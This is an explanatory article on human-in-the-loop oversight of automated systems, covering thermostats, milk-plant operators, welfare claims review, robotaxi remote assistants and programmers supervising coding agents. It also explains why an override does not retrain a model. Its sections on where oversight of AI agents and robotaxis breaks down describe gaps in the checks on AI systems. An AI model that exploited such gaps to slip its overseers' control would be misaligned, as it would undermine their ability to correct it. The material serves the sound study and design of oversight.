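# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated systems: what operators do, why their corrections do not by themselves improve the model, and where oversight fails

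## Control loops and learning loops

Human-in-the-loop oversight means keeping a person in charge of an automated system while it runs. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee chemical plants, caseworkers oversee software that decides benefit claims, and programmers oversee AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks). The person in charge is called the operator, and an operator who approves or overturns individual decisions is called a reviewer. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) sums up the operator's job as supervision, exception control, optimisation and maintenance. The job is older than modern AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from control engineering.

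The "loop" in "human-in-the-loop" can be a control loop or a learning loop. A control loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a system's behaviour within bounds. In a learning loop, human input becomes training data and changes the system's model, the part that turns a case into a prediction or a decision. A person can take part in either loop without taking part in the other.

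### A thermostat and its supervisor

A thermostat is one of the simplest control loops. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen (the setpoint), and switches the heating on or off. With a setpoint of 20 degrees, it might switch on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. The heating warms the room, which changes the next reading, and the cycle repeats. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, describes a control loop more generally as a system that keeps adjusting its actions based on their effects to reach or hold a desired state. Industrial controllers follow the same pattern with more refinement. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an industrial oven whose controller also filters noise from the readings, anticipates trends and prevents the temperature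 from overshooting.

A thermostat cannot check whether its setpoint is right or its thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees and the setpoint is higher, the heating runs all night. Suppose an office building has a thermostat in every room and a caretaker who monitors them all on a screen. The caretaker lowers the setpoints for the weekend, sees that one radiator has been on for nine hours, and shuts it off by hand. Most of the time, the thermostats run without the caretaker intervening.

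Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Rahwan quotes a definition by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. Under this definition, the operator gives a computer instructions only now and then but gets information back from it all the time. Meanwhile the computer runs a control loop of its own, acting on the process through effectors such as motors, valves and heaters.

There are therefore two control loops, one inside the other. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a low-level loop between the computer and the process and a high-level loop between the person and the computer. The person interprets what is happening and specifies subgoals, which the computer pursues automatically. The paper then divides the computer into one part that faces the operator and one or more parts at the process, because delay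 or limited bandwidth typically separates them. When signals are delayed, fast corrections have to be made at the process. Remote machinery was an early case. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators.

The caretaker's intervention stops the overheating in one room. It leaves the thermostat's switching rule exactly as it was.

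### A spam filter and its users

Rahwan's everyday example of learning from people is the button that marks an email as spam. A simple filter might hold a weight for every word, add up the weights of the words in a message, and send the message to the spam folder if the total passes a threshold. The weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A message that offers cheap loans might score just under the threshold and reach a user's inbox, and the user then clicks "spam".

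The click moves the message out of the inbox. The mail service also stores a copy, labelled "spam", with other users' labelled messages. At the next training run, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the filter's outputs agree more closely with the labels across the whole collection. The weights for "cheap" and "loans" rise a little, and the new version catches some messages that the old one would have let through.

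The click here both moves the message and stores a label, but a programmer could easily separate these functions. If the mail program only moved the message, the click would be an override, a human decision that replaces the system's output in one case. If the program only stored the label, it would just be collecting training data. The override affects this message immediately, while the label affects other messages later, and only after somebody has trained a new version of the model.

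Rahwan applies the term "active learning" to the spam button a little loosely. Strictly, in active learning the algorithm selects the examples for people to label, whereas email users label whatever they happen to notice. Many people in learning loops are not users. In the simplest form Rahwan describes, hired workers label data, and such labels produced the benchmarks behind major advances in computer vision. These workers may finish months before anyone runs the model on a real case.

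The aim of a learning loop is a better model. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost by drawing on human knowledge and experience. That aim does not require anyone to watch the finished model at work, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) states that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight".

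### One phrase for both

Control engineers were the first to use the phrase "human in the loop". Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand, and the earliest clear printed use they found was in a 1958 progress report by the US Naval Research Laboratory. A manual search can miss things, so the phrase may have appeared in print earlier, and they think engineers were probably already saying it, or something close to it, in the mid-1940s. The phrase was used in missile fire control, where a gunner or tracker was one link in a chain of electrical and mechanical parts.

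In that period, "human in the loop" meant a person acting as a component of a control system. Birmingham and Taylor, whose 1954 paper Anderson and Fort discuss at length, studied operators in this role and observed that people change their behaviour to suit the equipment. This helped designers, because a person would make the best of a poor system, but it also meant that a mathematical description of an operator in one control loop did not apply to another. They advised designers to give the operator no task "more complex than that of a simple amplifier" where practicable. They also recognised that people monitor machines for safety, but treated this as a separate role.

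Later writers used "human in the loop" more broadly. Anderson and Fort found it used in 1988 for simulations in which people act in real time, and in the 1990s for almost any human involvement with a computer. By 1993 it was also used in machine learning to mean a person who trains an algorithm. The older meanings stayed in use, and Anderson and Fort found almost no debate about which was right.

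As a result, one expression now covers work with different purposes. Rahwan pointed out in 2017 that a human in the loop can be a means to improve a system's accuracy or to regulate its behaviour. His example of regulation is a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because somebody typed the wrong age into the file. A person who sees the applicant's photograph may catch the mistake and correct the decision, even though there may be nothing wrong with the scoring model.

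AI agents have brought the meanings of "human-in-the-loop" closer together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three traditions that combine in the role of a person using an agent. The person has a duty to prevent unintended harm, which comes from aviation, and a duty to authorise consequential actions, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. As in machine learning, a developer may also use the person's interactions to train the model further. The paper's definition of human-in-the-loop includes people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. This fairly describes current usage, but somebody who reads that a product has "a human in the loop" learns very little about what the human does.

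Wilson and colleagues are harsher, applying the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to the use of the phrase to make a system sound safe. They recommend asking first whether the person acts during training or while the system is making decisions. This is good advice, but the same person can do both. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of factory systems, describes operators who keep the final say over the machine's recommendations while their feedback also refines the diagnostic model behind them. Wilson and colleagues regard this kind of interactive learning as nowhere near deployment where decisions have serious consequences. The factory survey and the account of AI agents by Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training and use are less separate than that, at least in the collection of feedback. In such cases, one has to ask whether each action, such as a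 click, changes the present case, the next version of the model, or both.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop" for systems that decide about people. In a robot, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back out to the actuators, so the path returns to where it began. A decision system draws information from many places, and nobody routinely sends the outcome back to them. The objection has force, since a welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim gets no feedback on the error unless, say, the claimant appeals. Still, a reviewer who reads a claim, judges it and can change the decision is sensing, deciding and acting, and so exercises control in the ordinary sense even with little feedback about the result. A person who only receives reports is in what Wilson and colleagues call an information loop, knowing what is going on but not normally expected to act.

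### In, on and out of the loop

People who control a running system may intervene before it acts or while it is acting. The best-known terms for this come from the military. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in" it as before. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used three categories that were by then common. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires while supervised by an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input.

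The division carries over to other systems as follows.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person must act, or can act, before an automated output takes effect. A payment that waits for a signature is the strict form. A looser form is a letter that the system holds until evening, so that a clerk has time to stop it.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts by default, and a person watches and may intervene. The caretaker with the thermostats works in this way.
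- **Fully automatic operation** (human out of the loop): outputs take effect with no person in a position to stop or change them as they occur. People still design, install and repair the system.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) associates on-the-loop work with supervisory control and lists its advantages as scale and efficiency, since one person can watch far more than they can approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position called "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, for instance by requiring individual approval only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable.

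The use of these labels varies. The European Commission's expert group on AI, in its 2019 guidelines, used "on the loop" for a person who monitors the system and can intervene in its design cycle, and Anderson and Fort note that some publications say "over the loop" where others say "on". A label also doesn't guarantee that the operator has the power it implies. Human Rights Watch describes a German air-defence gun, the Mantis, whose operator "only has to monitor" it, but could not establish from its sources whether the operator could override the gun or only watch it. Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous when a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. It seems right to classify a person's position by what they can actually do in the time available.

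### A claims office

An invented example shows how the arrangements combine in one office. A welfare agency's automated system handles 10,000 benefit claims a day. Its model gets 200 of them wrong, meaning that without review it would pay a claim the rules exclude or refuse one they allow. The system refers 500 claims to human reviewers because the model is uncertain about them, and 80 of the 200 errors are among these. It decides the other 9,500 claims automatically, including the remaining 120 errors.

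| Route | Claims per day | Model errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to reviewers | 500 | 80 |
| Decided automatically | 9,500 | 120 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 |

In this invented example, an agency processes 9,500 claims fully automatically and refers 500 to human reviewers. The referred claims are exceptions, meaning cases that the automation cannot or should not settle. The agency has humans in the loop for these claims because a reviewer must make each decision before it goes out. When a reviewer overrides the model, the claimant gets a different decision that day, but the model changes only if the agency also stores the reviewer's decision as a label and trains a new version on it.

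## What human operators do

The reviewers in the claims office only decide the claims that the system refers to them, but many operators have several tasks. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides supervision into planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Rahwan's list of supervision, exception control, optimisation and maintenance largely overlaps with Sheridan's. Rahwan only names the four tasks, so Sheridan's list is easier to follow through a working day.

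### A night shift at a milk-powder plant

An operator on the night shift at a plant that dries milk into powder might oversee a controller that keeps the air leaving the dryer at 90 degrees. At that temperature, the powder comes out with about 4 per cent water.

The operator begins by planning. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines this as deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. On a milk dryer, for example, the operator chooses which of two products to run first and when to stop the dryer for cleaning. The operator then programs the computer by entering these decisions as a temperature, a feed rate and a stopping time, which need not involve writing code. The next step is monitoring, in which the operator watches the screen and makes small adjustments while the automatic control continues, such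 as slowing the feed when a thicker batch of milk arrives.

The laboratory reports that a sample contains only 3 per cent water, although the screen still shows 90 degrees. To diagnose the problem, the operator compares the thermometer with a second one further along the duct and finds that the first reads three degrees low. The controller has therefore been adding too much heat to keep the reading at 90. The operator intervenes by switching the heater to manual control, turning it down and setting aside the over-dried powder. To learn from the fault, the operator notes in the log that this thermometer drifts after about forty hours of running, and the next plan includes an earlier cleaning stop.

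In Sheridan's list it is the operator who learns. The controller follows the same rule the week after, with a new stopping time.

Sheridan and Hennessy's version of the cycle has five steps because it does not list diagnosis separately. The steps repeat at different speeds. Operators alternate between monitoring and adjusting with little or no delay. They go from intervening back to giving new instructions after a longer delay, and from learning back to planning after the longest delay. Sheridan and Hennessy also mark which functions are relevant in each of four plant states: starting or stopping, normal running, managing a fault, and standing idle for maintenance, repair or lack of demand. They mark monitoring as relevant in all four.

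In Rahwan's terms, watching the screen is supervision, dealing with the bad thermometer is exception control, and slowing the feed and moving the cleaning stop are optimisation. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief that people were far better than any computer-based controller at optimising in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not quantify the criteria or the equations. Controllers have improved a great deal since then, but that reason still holds wherever nobody has written down what a good result would be.

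The division of work among operators varies, since a cockpit has one or two and a large control room may have dozens. The division between people and machines also varies. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger emergency safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, when something goes extremely wrong and there is no time to think. The operators take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures themselves because these need some working out.

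### Maintenance

Sheridan's six functions do not list maintenance separately. Sheridan and Hennessy include it under intervening, as one reason to interrupt automatic control. This understates its importance, since much of what keeps an automated system within bounds happens before anything goes wrong.

At the milk plant, somebody has to recalibrate the thermometer against a reference instrument, check whether the others have drifted too, and review the alarms. The dryer's 95-degree alarm could not have helped, because the controller was holding the false reading at 90. A more useful alarm would sound when the two thermometers differ by more than two degrees. With a limit of half a degree, ordinary fluctuations would trigger it all night, and the operators would soon ignore it.

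After cleaning, the operator restarts the dryer in stages and checks that the controller has loaded tonight's settings rather than last week's. Finally, the shift manager may change the written procedure so that night staff compare the two thermometers every four hours.

Decision software also needs drift checks, in which an operator compares recent cases with earlier ones. Suppose that the claims system, which normally refers 500 claims a day to reviewers, starts to refer 900. The claimants may have changed, or the agency may have issued a new form on which people leave one box empty. The operator has to find the cause before deciding whether to fix the form, change the threshold for referral or ask for a new model.

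An override decides the outcome of one case, while maintenance affects every later case. Most maintenance changes instruments, settings or procedures, but not the trained model.

### What the designer could not automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who automates a plant to get rid of unreliable operators still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them.

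The milk plant fits this description. Holding a temperature steady is easy to automate, and the controller does it all night. Noticing that the laboratory result and the screen disagree, and working out why, is much harder to specify in advance, so the night operator has to do it. That operator has also had less practice running the dryer by hand than operators had before the controller was installed, and skills fade with disuse.

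Bainbridge was writing about industrial process control, but her point applies to most of the systems below, with two qualifications. Leftover tasks are not always hard, since some remain with people because automating them isn't worth the money. An organisation may also reserve a decision for a person even though a machine could make it, for reasons such as fairness to the people affected. A designer who wants to know why an operator has a task should therefore ask whether a machine can't do it, nobody has bothered to automate it, or someone has decided a person should do it.

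### How much the person can change

Operators also differ in how much they can affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how often the machine sends a question to a person whose answer can change the outcome. It uses the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, pass a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may answer wrongly or may reply with a stop symbol, which halts the machine without any output.

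A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which outputs are possible. A program that asks an official for comments but sends the same letter whatever the official types has not made a real query. The power to stop the machine does not count towards this test. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three resulting arrangements with a route planner and the driver of a car.

| Arrangement | Real queries | The route planner |
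|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The planner presents one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The planner presents several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver takes part throughout, from where and when to travel to the type of route and the number of stops |

In trivial monitoring, the machine's output depends only on its input, and the person decides whether to let the output through. In an endpoint action, which mathematicians call a many-one reduction, the machine does part of the computation and the person does the rest, and the person's answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, the work passes back and forth between them, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

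The mathematical classification does not account for how much a person can take in. Suppose the planner asks the driver twenty yes-or-no questions. Chiodo and colleagues note that it could instead list every combination at the end and let the driver choose, which would turn the exchange into an endpoint action. A driver can manage twenty questions, but the list would have 2^20, or 1,048,576, routes, which is too many to read. The classification therefore has to be used with some knowledge of what people can manage.

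Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, arguing that it has the greatest potential for safety and that every real query gives the person some information about what the machine is doing at that point. That potential may not be fully realised in practice, because their analysis treats the oracle, the person answering the queries, as fixed. Someone who answers forty questions in an hour will probably answer the last ones less carefully than the first.

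The stop button is also more useful than the name "trivial monitoring" suggests. Chiodo and colleagues describe the power to stop as a crucial safety role. They add that a person who has to correct an output must be about as capable as the machine at the original task, whereas a person who aborts it only has to recognise that something is wrong. For example, a passenger who cannot plan a route can still see that the car is heading into a flooded street.

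### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Driverless taxis have created a new kind of operator, the remote assistant, who helps cars from an office that may be on another continent. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how these operators work, and he published the replies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, summarises them.

The companies insist that the assistants advise and do not drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares their advice to the help that dispatchers give human truckers. Waymo (2026), the largest operation described in the replies, reports that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars for each assistant on duty and, averaged over the week, about 34 rides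 per assistant per hour.

In its letter to the senator, Waymo explained that its assistants respond only when a car's software sends a request, so they do not have to watch 43 cars at once. The software sends requests in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who provides information or advice, usually within seconds, and then returns to a general pool to await a request from another car. The car's software remains in control throughout, and Waymo stated that in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the situation itself before an answer arrives.

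An assistant may be asked to check whether a car is clean or occupied, or to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion or delay acting on it. In one case Waymo describes, a car held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the assistant suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, responds to collisions, talks to police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

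Assistants at other companies have different powers. At May Mobility, they can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes but that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's reply lists commands to nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, change its destination and reboot its systems. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take control of a car moving at no more than 2 miles an hour and drive it themselves at up to 10. Waymo's specialists have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

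Shift lengths also vary. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, while Aurora's assistants work twelve hours by day or by night. Tesla's staff typically spend seven and a half hours of a shift in active work. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have retrained. It also retrains all its assistants every six months, and Zoox gives extra training when its tools change or its cars begin to serve new areas. This training is also a form of maintenance, since an operator's knowledge of the system can go out of date.

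This arrangement divides Sheridan's functions between software and people. Software does most of the monitoring, in that it determines when a situation needs a person. The assistants work almost entirely on exceptions and never get to know a particular car or journey. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but the company considers them out of the loop until a request arrives.

Markey asked how often the cars request help and in what proportion of cases the human input changes the car's plan. All seven companies refused to say. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests would not be informative because the software resolves so many of them itself. That objection is fair for the raw count, but it doesn't apply to the proportion, which would have shown how much the cars depend on people.

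The difference between advice and control may also matter less than the companies suggest. The senator's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all the companies had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that an assistant's answer can be a real query in Chiodo and colleagues' sense, with consequences on the road, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

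### People who supervise AI agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent does much more of the work on Sheridan's list than a robotaxi assistant does. The programmer decides what to build, writes the instructions, watches the agent work, and steps in when it goes wrong. The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of the company's own agent, Claude Code.

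Anthropic measured the agent's work in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Most supervision of this agent therefore consists of short exchanges, with a few long stretches in which the agent works alone.

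Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. The more experienced users also more often let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving actions in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because a user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, and so has little need to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

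Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 19 per cent, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements, none of which implies a mistake by the agent.

On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The reasons for which the agent stopped during sessions show what it needed people for:

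- In 35 per cent of cases it offered a choice between approaches.
- In 21 per cent it needed diagnostic information or test results.
- In 13 per cent the request was vague or incomplete.
- In 12 per cent it lacked a password or some other form of access.
- In 11 per cent it wanted approval before acting.

Choosing an approach and clarifying a request are part of what Sheridan calls planning and programming. Approval, which people tend to associate most with a human in the loop, accounts for only about a ninth of the stops. Claude classified the reasons itself, and all the sessions come from one company's product, so small differences between the percentages should not be given much importance.

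In Anthropic's data on its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The remaining supervision takes up a lot of time. In a later analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

Research agents work on longer tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing and several agents take on bounded pieces of it.

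### Reviewing after the event

Some operators review a system's work only after it is finished. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight statistics tutors at a German university for three months. The tutors' job included overseeing an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave written feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

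The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they did this and found the workload manageable, but they disliked the work, which they described as boring and repetitive. One said that it felt "like a chore". Their main complaint was that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. They were also unsure what they were aiming for. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and taking the opposite view in another.

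For most of the period the feedback had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before exposing students to any changes. In the ninth week, the researchers used the recurring points to revise the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives with every conversation. They instructed the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the difference. The researchers also gave the tutors a way to message students directly, which some used to address specific misunderstandings. Afterwards the tutors had a clearer idea of what the work was for, but were still unsure whether their own comments mattered.

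Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how common such complaints are, but their uncertainty was reasonable. They read each conversation after it had ended, too late to change what the student had been told, and their feedback changed the assistant's later behaviour only once.

Operators may also have to work out how to check the system's output. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Many of them went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the system's typical errors or focused on borderline marks. An employer who only tells someone to "review the output" leaves this planning to the reviewer.

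### Purposes other than catching errors

Human oversight can also serve purposes other than making the system behave better. In Rahwan's view, a human in the loop also provides an "accountable entity", someone who will bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues add that oversight preserves human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives.

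The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give a longer list in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Some of the roles they identify do concern performance, such as correcting errors and bias or acting as a backup when the system fails. The others are different:

- **Justification:** a person gives reasons for a decision, which may make it more legitimate in the eyes of those it affects.
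- **Dignity:** a person deals with somebody's case because it would be disrespectful to leave it to a machine.
- **Accountability:** a person answers for the result and can face blame or liability. Whether that is fair depends on how much power the person had.
- **Standing in:** a person represents human values in the process, or serves as evidence that the organisation has done something about a concern.
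- **Friction:** a person slows the process down, which can be useful where speed itself is dangerous.
- **Employment:** a person keeps a job that automation would otherwise remove.
- **Interface:** a person helps others to deal with the system.

Several of these roles appear in the robotaxi companies' letters. Waymo's response team acts as an interface when it talks to riders and police after a collision. Tesla told the senator that its remote assistance positions support safety and also create "meaningful, high-quality American jobs".

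These purposes can conflict with one another and with accuracy. A reviewer who hears every claimant in person respects their dignity but slows the office down, so other claimants wait longer for their money. A person whose main function is to represent human values may have no power to change anything, in which case their presence reassures the public without protecting it.

They also call for different tests. Suppose a reviewer at the claims office checks 500 refusals in a month, all of them correct, and agrees with every one. The reviewer has not made the decisions more accurate. The work may still have been worth paying for if the reviewer telephoned each claimant, explained the refusal and listened to any objection. But if the reviewer only clicked "agree", it is hard to see how the claimants benefited.

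## Why a correction does not improve the model

An override doesn't change the model unless somebody later trains it on the correction. This follows from how models work, but it rests on assumptions that don't always hold.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a benefit claimant has two part-time jobs, and the claims office's model counts the pay from one of them twice. The total then exceeds the income limit, so the model outputs "refuse". A reviewer reads the payslips, notices the double counting and pays the claim.

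In symbols, x is the claim and θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. The model computes an output f(x, θ), which in this case is "refuse". The reviewer looks at the claim and the output and makes a final decision d, which in this case is "pay". Training is a separate procedure, T, which takes the current parameters and a collection of labelled examples, D, and returns new parameters:

θ_new = T(θ, D)

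The reviewer has changed the decision d, but the model's parameters θ change only when somebody runs the training procedure T, and the reviewer's decision affects them only if somebody has added it to the training data D. If the same claim arrives tomorrow, f(x, θ) will be "refuse" again. Exact repeats are rare, but the model will make the same double-counting error for other claimants with similar payslips, and a reviewer will have to catch each error separately.

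A correction does not improve the model if the parameters stay fixed between training runs, the output depends only on the input and the parameters, and nobody has trained the model on the correction. Many language models generate words partly at random, so the same input may give a different output tomorrow, but the correction does not change the probability of the error.

The learning in Sheridan's list is done by the operator, and it can still improve the final decisions while θ stays the same. A reviewer who has seen the double counting several times will start to check for second jobs. If that reviewer leaves without telling anyone about the check, the office loses the improvement.

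### The claims office after review

Suppose reviewers at the claims office correct 60 of the model's 80 errors among the referred claims but also wrongly overturn 30 of the 420 referred claims that the model got right.

| | Referred claims | Automatic claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Model errors | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 60 | 0 | 60 |
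| Errors the reviewers introduce | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Model accuracy | 84.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| System accuracy | 90.0% | 98.7% | 98.3% |

Model accuracy is the share of cases that the model alone gets right, and system accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right after people have intervened. If reviewers correct c errors and introduce w errors among N claims, then:

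system accuracy = model accuracy + (c − w) / N

In this case, the reviewers raise accuracy by (60 − 30) / 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. They would add nothing if they introduced as many errors as they corrected. An agency that reported all 90 overrides as "errors caught" would overstate the net gain of 30 threefold.

Perfect reviewers would correct all 80 errors and introduce none, which would raise system accuracy to 98.8 per cent. The other 120 errors would remain because no reviewer sees those claims. The agency could reduce these errors by referring more claims to reviewers, checking a sample of the automatic decisions or training a better model, but only training changes θ.

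If the reviewers go on strike and the agency issues the model's output for every claim, the number of errors returns to 200 that same day, even if the reviewers have corrected 15,000 errors over 250 working days. If the agency had instead trained a new model that made only 170 errors on its own, it would keep that improvement during the strike.

The same figure of 98.3 per cent could therefore describe a better model alone or a worse model with reviewers. A buyer who relies on that figure and then cuts the review team may get worse results than expected. The overall difference is small in this example because reviewers see only one claim in twenty. Among those claims, the difference is between 84 and 90 per cent.

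### What people build oversight for

A further claim is that people build oversight to control a system's behaviour, not to make the model more accurate. Some sources support this claim more strongly than others.

Rahwan gives this claim limited support, since he calls a human in the loop "not only" a means to improve accuracy, so improving accuracy can still be one of the purposes. In his account of regulation, the person identifies and corrects misbehaviour, and is accountable if the system causes harm. For example, if the vision system on an armed drone mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the operator, "it is hoped", overrides it.

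Someone has to catch a drone's mistake in a tight control loop, before the weapon fires. Rahwan accepts that the person accountable for a system can work in a much slower loop, and gives the example of an autonomous vehicle's programmers, whose development cycle lasts several years. Those programmers can change the model, and presumably will if it causes an accident, so the same person can be responsible for both improving the model and answering for its behaviour.

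Operators sometimes intervene when the model has made no mistake, which is a stronger reason to separate control from accuracy. After a flood, for example, the welfare agency might suspend all automatic refusals for a week because claimants cannot get to their documents. The model may be classifying claims as well as before, but the agency doesn't want the refusals to take effect. Training the model as if each suspended refusal had been an error would be a bad idea.

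Rahwan also thinks that oversight by a single operator suits goals nobody contests, such as landing a plane safely. He argues that society has to agree on how to divide risk between a driverless car's passengers and pedestrians before anyone can check a system against that trade-off. Corrections depend on the same kind of agreement. If two reviewers disagree about how strict the agency should be, each may "correct" decisions that the other would have left alone, and training on their overrides will not show which of them is right.

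Wilson and colleagues take a firmer position. They argue that, in current practice, decision systems apply models that were trained earlier, so training has finished before the reviewer sees the case. They also state that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. This means that labeling data is not a form of oversight, but it does not follow that supervisors never help a model to learn.

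Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use these terms almost the other way round. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decisions and people guide it, often by labelling data or giving advice to improve the model. One example is a video recommendation service that takes users' corrections into account. If a person decides and the AI assists, they call the system "AI-in-the-loop". Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. The software suggests that the physician reconsider because of the diabetes. She may change the prescription, or keep it because the patient is in acute pain. She could treat the patient without the software, whereas the video service could not recommend anything without its model.

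Natarajan and colleagues distinguish systems in which the AI decides from those in which a person decides, mainly because of how people evaluate them. When the AI decides, developers typically measure accuracy and related quantities. When a person decides, Natarajan and colleagues want more emphasis on the effect on that person and on wider goals, such as patients' health. They also recommend testing what happens when a component is removed, since the task existed without the AI, which may not be necessary.

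Who decides and whether the model learns are separate questions, which helps to explain why these writers seem to disagree. All four combinations occur:

| | Parameters stay fixed | Human input goes into training |
|---|---|---|
| **The system decides** | Claims decided automatically while staff watch the totals | A video service that learns from users' corrections |
| **A person decides** | Claims referred to a reviewer whose decisions nobody uses for training | Factory operators whose feedback refines a diagnostic model |

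The claims office appears twice in the left-hand column because the software decides most claims and reviewers decide the rest. Natarajan and colleagues expect such mixtures and describe the two types as usually nested, with well-defined tasks, such as identifying drug interactions, inside less well-defined ones, such as general diagnosis.

### Why not let every correction change the model?

Developers could instead update the model as soon as a reviewer overturns one of its decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term "continuous learning" for software that changes its own model automatically, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Developers have good reasons to be more cautious.

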